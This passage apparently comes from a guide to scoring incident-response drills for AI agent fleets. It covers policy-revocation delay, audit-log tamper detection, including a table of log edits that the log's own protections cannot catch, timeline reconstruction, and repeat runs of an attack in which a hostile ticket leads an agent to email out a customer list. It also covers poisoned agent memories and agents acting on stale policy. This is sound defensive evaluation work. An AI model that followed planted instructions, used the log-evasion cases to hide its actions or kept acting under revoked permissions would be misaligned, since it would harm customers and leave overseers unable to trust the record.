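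$$\text{time to effect} = \max_i\,(t_i - t_p)$$

In the drill, this is 6 minutes. The median is 5 seconds and the mean is about 23 seconds. The 95th percentile is also 5 seconds, because 38 of 40 agents is exactly 95%. A dashboard that showed only the median and the 95th percentile would hide both late agents.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured this delay for a component that checks every 5 seconds whether an agent's authority is still valid. After a revocation, the component took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start rejecting every request. These figures are close to what we would expect from 5-second polling, since a revocation falls halfway between two checks on average and the network adds a little delay. They apply while the component can reach the revocation service.

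*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested two policy engines, one controlling a file system and the other a database. When updates reached both engines, they denied all 225 test calls. When the researchers cut off updates to the file system's engine, it allowed all 112 of its calls, while the database's engine denied all 113 of its own. The combined denial rate of 50.2% describes neither engine, so the company should measure each enforcement point separately. This was a small test on one machine, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

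### Actions decided under the old policy

The harm from a slow rollout depends on how much the agents do while they wait. If agent $i$ makes $r_i$ calls a minute, the expected number of calls decided under the old policy is

$$N_{\text{old}} = \sum_i r_i\,(t_i - t_p)$$

The two late agents make $2 \times 3 \times 6 = 36$ calls. The other 38 agents make about $38 \times 3 \times \tfrac{5}{60} = 9.5$. The late agents therefore make nearly 80% of the calls, although they are only 5% of the agents.

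PRISM's 0.574-millisecond reload would hardly change this, because all 40 agents together make two calls a second, or about 0.001 of a call during the reload. The company would gain much more by pausing any agent whose enforcement point hasn't confirmed the new policy within 15 seconds. The two late agents would then make 1.5 calls on average instead of 36.

Most of those 36 calls may be harmless. To find out, the company can run them through the new policy and count the ones it would have refused. If one call in twelve is an outbound email, three forbidden actions went through during the delay. Emails that the gateway released before 10:12 but that arrived later belong in a separate count. *Permission to Retry* makes the same distinction, because a late effect of an earlier decision has a different remedy from a new action that the system should have refused.

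Counting actions can change which design looks better. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated several ways to withdraw agents' permissions. In one scenario, an agent suddenly sped up to 12 operations per time step. Pushing the withdrawal out to all the agents took 10 steps and let through 108 unauthorised operations, while an agent that checked its permission periodically was out of date for only about 2 steps. In another scenario, with fast agents on a fixed schedule, periodic checking let through 2,400 unauthorised operations. The company should therefore run its drill at the agents' busiest realistic rate.

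### Tamper detection and false alarms

To test the log check, organisers make many copies of a log, alter some of them and ask the checking program to judge each one:

$$\text{tamper detection rate} = \frac{\text{altered logs flagged}}{\text{altered logs checked}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{unaltered logs flagged}}{\text{unaltered logs checked}}$$

The two rates must be reported together, because a program that flags everything detects all tampering. Chen and colleagues found an example among tools that watch for attacks on an agent's own files. One tool, which looks for unusual sequences of system calls, flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of 60 ordinary runs. A simple decision tree flagged only 3 of the ordinary runs, but it could judge just 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15 of those.

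The decision tree's result could appear as 15 of 23 (65%) or 15 of 55 (27%). The second figure is more useful to an operator with no other detector, since an attack the tool can't classify still gets through. For the same reason, a log checker that crashes or returns "unverifiable" hasn't passed the log, and organisers should count these outcomes separately.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce too many alarms when checks are frequent. A check every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about one false alarm a day. If real tampering happened once a year, staff would see about 350 false alarms for each real one and might stop investigating alarms.

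#### Choosing the tampering cases

The detection rate depends heavily on which changes the organisers make. Random deletions, like those in Tallam's test, rarely remove the end of a long log. Chen and colleagues were more systematic, combining file type, kind of change and size of change into a grid of 23 attacks. For an audit log, the intruder's access and the position of the last anchor matter more than the size of the change.

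| Change to the log | Intruder's access | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one record and leave the fingerprints alone | Log file | Hash chain |
| Delete the last 20 records | Log file | Saved head and record count |
| Replace the log with yesterday's copy | Log file | Newest outside anchor |
| Edit an anchored record and recompute everything after it | Log file and keys | Outside anchor |
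| Edit a record newer than the last anchor and recompute | Log file and keys | Another system's record of the action |
| Stop the logger from writing a record | Control of the logger | Another system's record of the action |

The log's own protections can't catch the last two changes. Organisers should still include them, because leaving them out would make the log seem safer than it is. They should report these results separately, because a combined rate would be misleading if they could raise it just by running more of the easy cases.

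Organisers should include some unaltered logs with innocent faults, such as a crash during a write, because ordinary logs alone would produce few false alarms. They should also report results for the ordinary and faulty logs separately. Otherwise, a test set with many crashes would exaggerate how often staff will see a false alarm in normal service.

#### How much 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the company runs 75 trials of each of the first four changes and the checker catches all 300. The true miss rate could still be above zero. The calculation behind the 300-email stage of the rollout, solved for the miss rate $m$, gives the highest rate consistent with no misses in $n$ independent trials at 95% confidence:

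$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 trials, $m$ is 0.99%, so the checker might still miss almost one change in a hundred. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. The limit is also weaker for each kind of change than for all four together. With 75 truncation trials, the company can only rule out a truncation miss rate above 3.9%.

These limits assume independent trials. A checking program gives the same answer every time it sees the same file, so making the same edit to the same log 75 times counts as one trial. Each trial should use a different log, position and length. Chen and colleagues treated 60 ordinary runs from 20 scenarios as 20 groups when calculating uncertainty, because runs of the same scenario resemble each other.

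The calculation also covers only changes drawn from the same mix. An intruder who finds an edit the checker misses will use it every time, so the miss rate for that intruder is 100%.

### How much investigators reconstruct

Detecting that someone altered the log is only part of the investigation. The responders also have to work out what the agent did. Let $A$ be the set of actions it really took and $\hat A$ the set in the responders' timeline:

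$$\text{share reconstructed} = \frac{|A \cap \hat A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{share correct} = \frac{|A \cap \hat A|}{|\hat A|}$$

Between 10:00 and 10:18, the misled agent makes 54 calls. If the responders list 50 calls and 48 match real ones, they have reconstructed 88.9% of the actions, and 96% of their timeline is correct. The second figure matters because a language model reading the log may invent events, and a very long list of guesses could match most of the real calls.

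Organisers need to decide what counts as a match before they start. An entry with the right tool but the wrong recipient shouldn't count. They should also score harmful actions separately, because the six missing calls could be six searches or the six emails that carried the customer list. These measures differ from Nian and colleagues' action coverage, which measures whether the log contains an action. Responders can overlook an action that is in the log, or use a mail server's records to recover one that isn't.

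### Legitimate work blocked and repeat attacks

Once the data rule is in force, the company needs to know whether it blocks normal work and whether it stops the attack:

$$\text{legitimate work blocked} = \frac{\text{legitimate actions refused or held}}{\text{legitimate actions attempted}}$$

$$\text{recurrence rate} = \frac{\text{repeat attacks that succeed}}{\text{repeat attacks that test the rule}}$$

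The first formula leaves out work that an agent never attempts because it is still following the old rules. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) measured this effect. Agents that acted on a saved copy of an old policy broke the current one in 120 of 240 tests. In a further comparison, the system checked the policy version of each proposed action. Agents that submitted only out-of-date proposals completed none of the 120 actions that the new policy allowed, while agents that reread the policy first completed all 120. The company should also count how many legitimate tasks the agents finish.

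Repairs can do similar damage. *MemSecBench* tested whether agents could remove poisoned memories without losing harmless ones. Where the poisoning had worked, 86.3% of cases passed the removal test but only 62.5% passed the preservation test, so measuring only removal would miss most of the failures.

To measure recurrence, organisers can repeat the attack after the response, as *STAIR* does. They should also try the hand-written variations from the policy replay. Some attempts won't test the rule, because the agent may ignore the hostile ticket or stop early. In one set of normal revocations in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, 17 of 20 runs made later calls, and the system denied all of those calls. The other three stopped after their first call, and the researchers labelled them "no exposure" instead of counting them as successes.

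Suppose the company runs 30 repeat attacks. In six, the agent never tries to send the data. Of the other 24, one succeeds, so the recurrence rate is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. Dividing by all 30 would give 3.3% and make the rule look more effective than it is, because six of those attacks never tested it.

### Keeping the true record separate

The organisers need a list of what happened that doesn't come from the log under test. Otherwise, the responders could score 100% while missing actions that the logger never recorded. Better sources are the script of the staged attack, the contents of the test mailboxes and a network recording made on another machine. Neither the agents nor the responders should have access to these.

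Chen and colleagues kept unchangeable descriptions of each run, copies of the files from before and after, and a separate set of raw system records. They also tested their recording tools with 16 combinations of operation and file type to check that the tools captured the changes they were supposed to. A company can do the same by making a few known calls before the drill and confirming that each appears in the organisers' record.

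The scoring program should calculate results from this evidence rather than accept the system's own report. The test protocol proposed by Ding and colleagues does this by rebuilding the agent's final state from answers to neutral questions and checking every rule without a language model as judge. In the 40-agent drill, the program should test whether each enforcement point refuses an email, rather than count how many report version 42.

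Responders shouldn't know whether the organisers altered any logs, or which ones. Some drills should contain no tampering, since otherwise a team can score well by always reporting it. One supervisor outside the response team should know about the exercise and be able to stop it if staff start changing the real system.

The test equipment can also fail. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one agent system and found that 26 had ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Labels in the original dataset attributed most of these failures to other agents. Hugging Face's responders ran into similar filters when they first tried to analyse their attack log. Organisers should therefore check for provider errors before blaming an agent or the response team.

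### Why one combined score misleads

A combined score can hide a complete failure. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks that test whether repeated runs identify the same recovery action as best. If every action fails, they all tie at zero and the runs agree perfectly, so the score looks stable even though the agent almost never recovers.

They prove that the problem goes beyond ties at zero. Suppose two equally costly actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time in one system, and 20% and 10% in another. In the first system, the actions fail 10% and 20% of the time, and the better one wins when it has fewer failures. In the second, they succeed 20% and 10% of the time, and the better one wins when it has more successes. The chances of a win or a tie are therefore the same for any number of trials, although the first system usually recovers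 and the second usually doesn't.

Ding and colleagues' protocol separately scores what a system must do, such as record a deletion, and what it must not do, such as reveal deleted data. Averaging the two scores would give undeserved credit for recovery to a system that stores nothing, since it would easily pass the second set of tests.

The company can instead set a limit for each measure before the drill and report every result. All the figures below are invented.

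| Measure | Result | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 3 h 18 min | 4 h | Yes |
| Recovery point gap | 4 h | 6 h | Yes |
| Time to contain | 18 min | 15 min | No |
| Time to effect | 6 min | 30 s | No |
| Calls decided under the old policy | About 46 | 20 | No |
| Altered logs detected (first four changes) | 300 of 300 | No misses | Yes |
| False alarms on unaltered logs | 2 of 100 | 3 | Yes |
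| Actions reconstructed | 48 of 54 | 50 | No |
| Legitimate emails refused or held | 12 of 800 | 24 | Yes |
| Repeat attacks that succeeded | 1 of 24 | None | No |

The company met five of its ten limits, but a score of 50% would be a poor guide to what needs fixing. Three of the five failures come from the two late enforcement points. If those points had loaded the ban in 5 seconds like the rest, containment would have taken just over 12 minutes, the agents would have made about 10 calls under the old policy, and the score would have risen to 80%, but the repeat attack would still have succeeded. Because that attack can leak the whole customer list, the company should fix the rule and run the repeat attacks again before it relies on the new policy, whatever the other nine results are.
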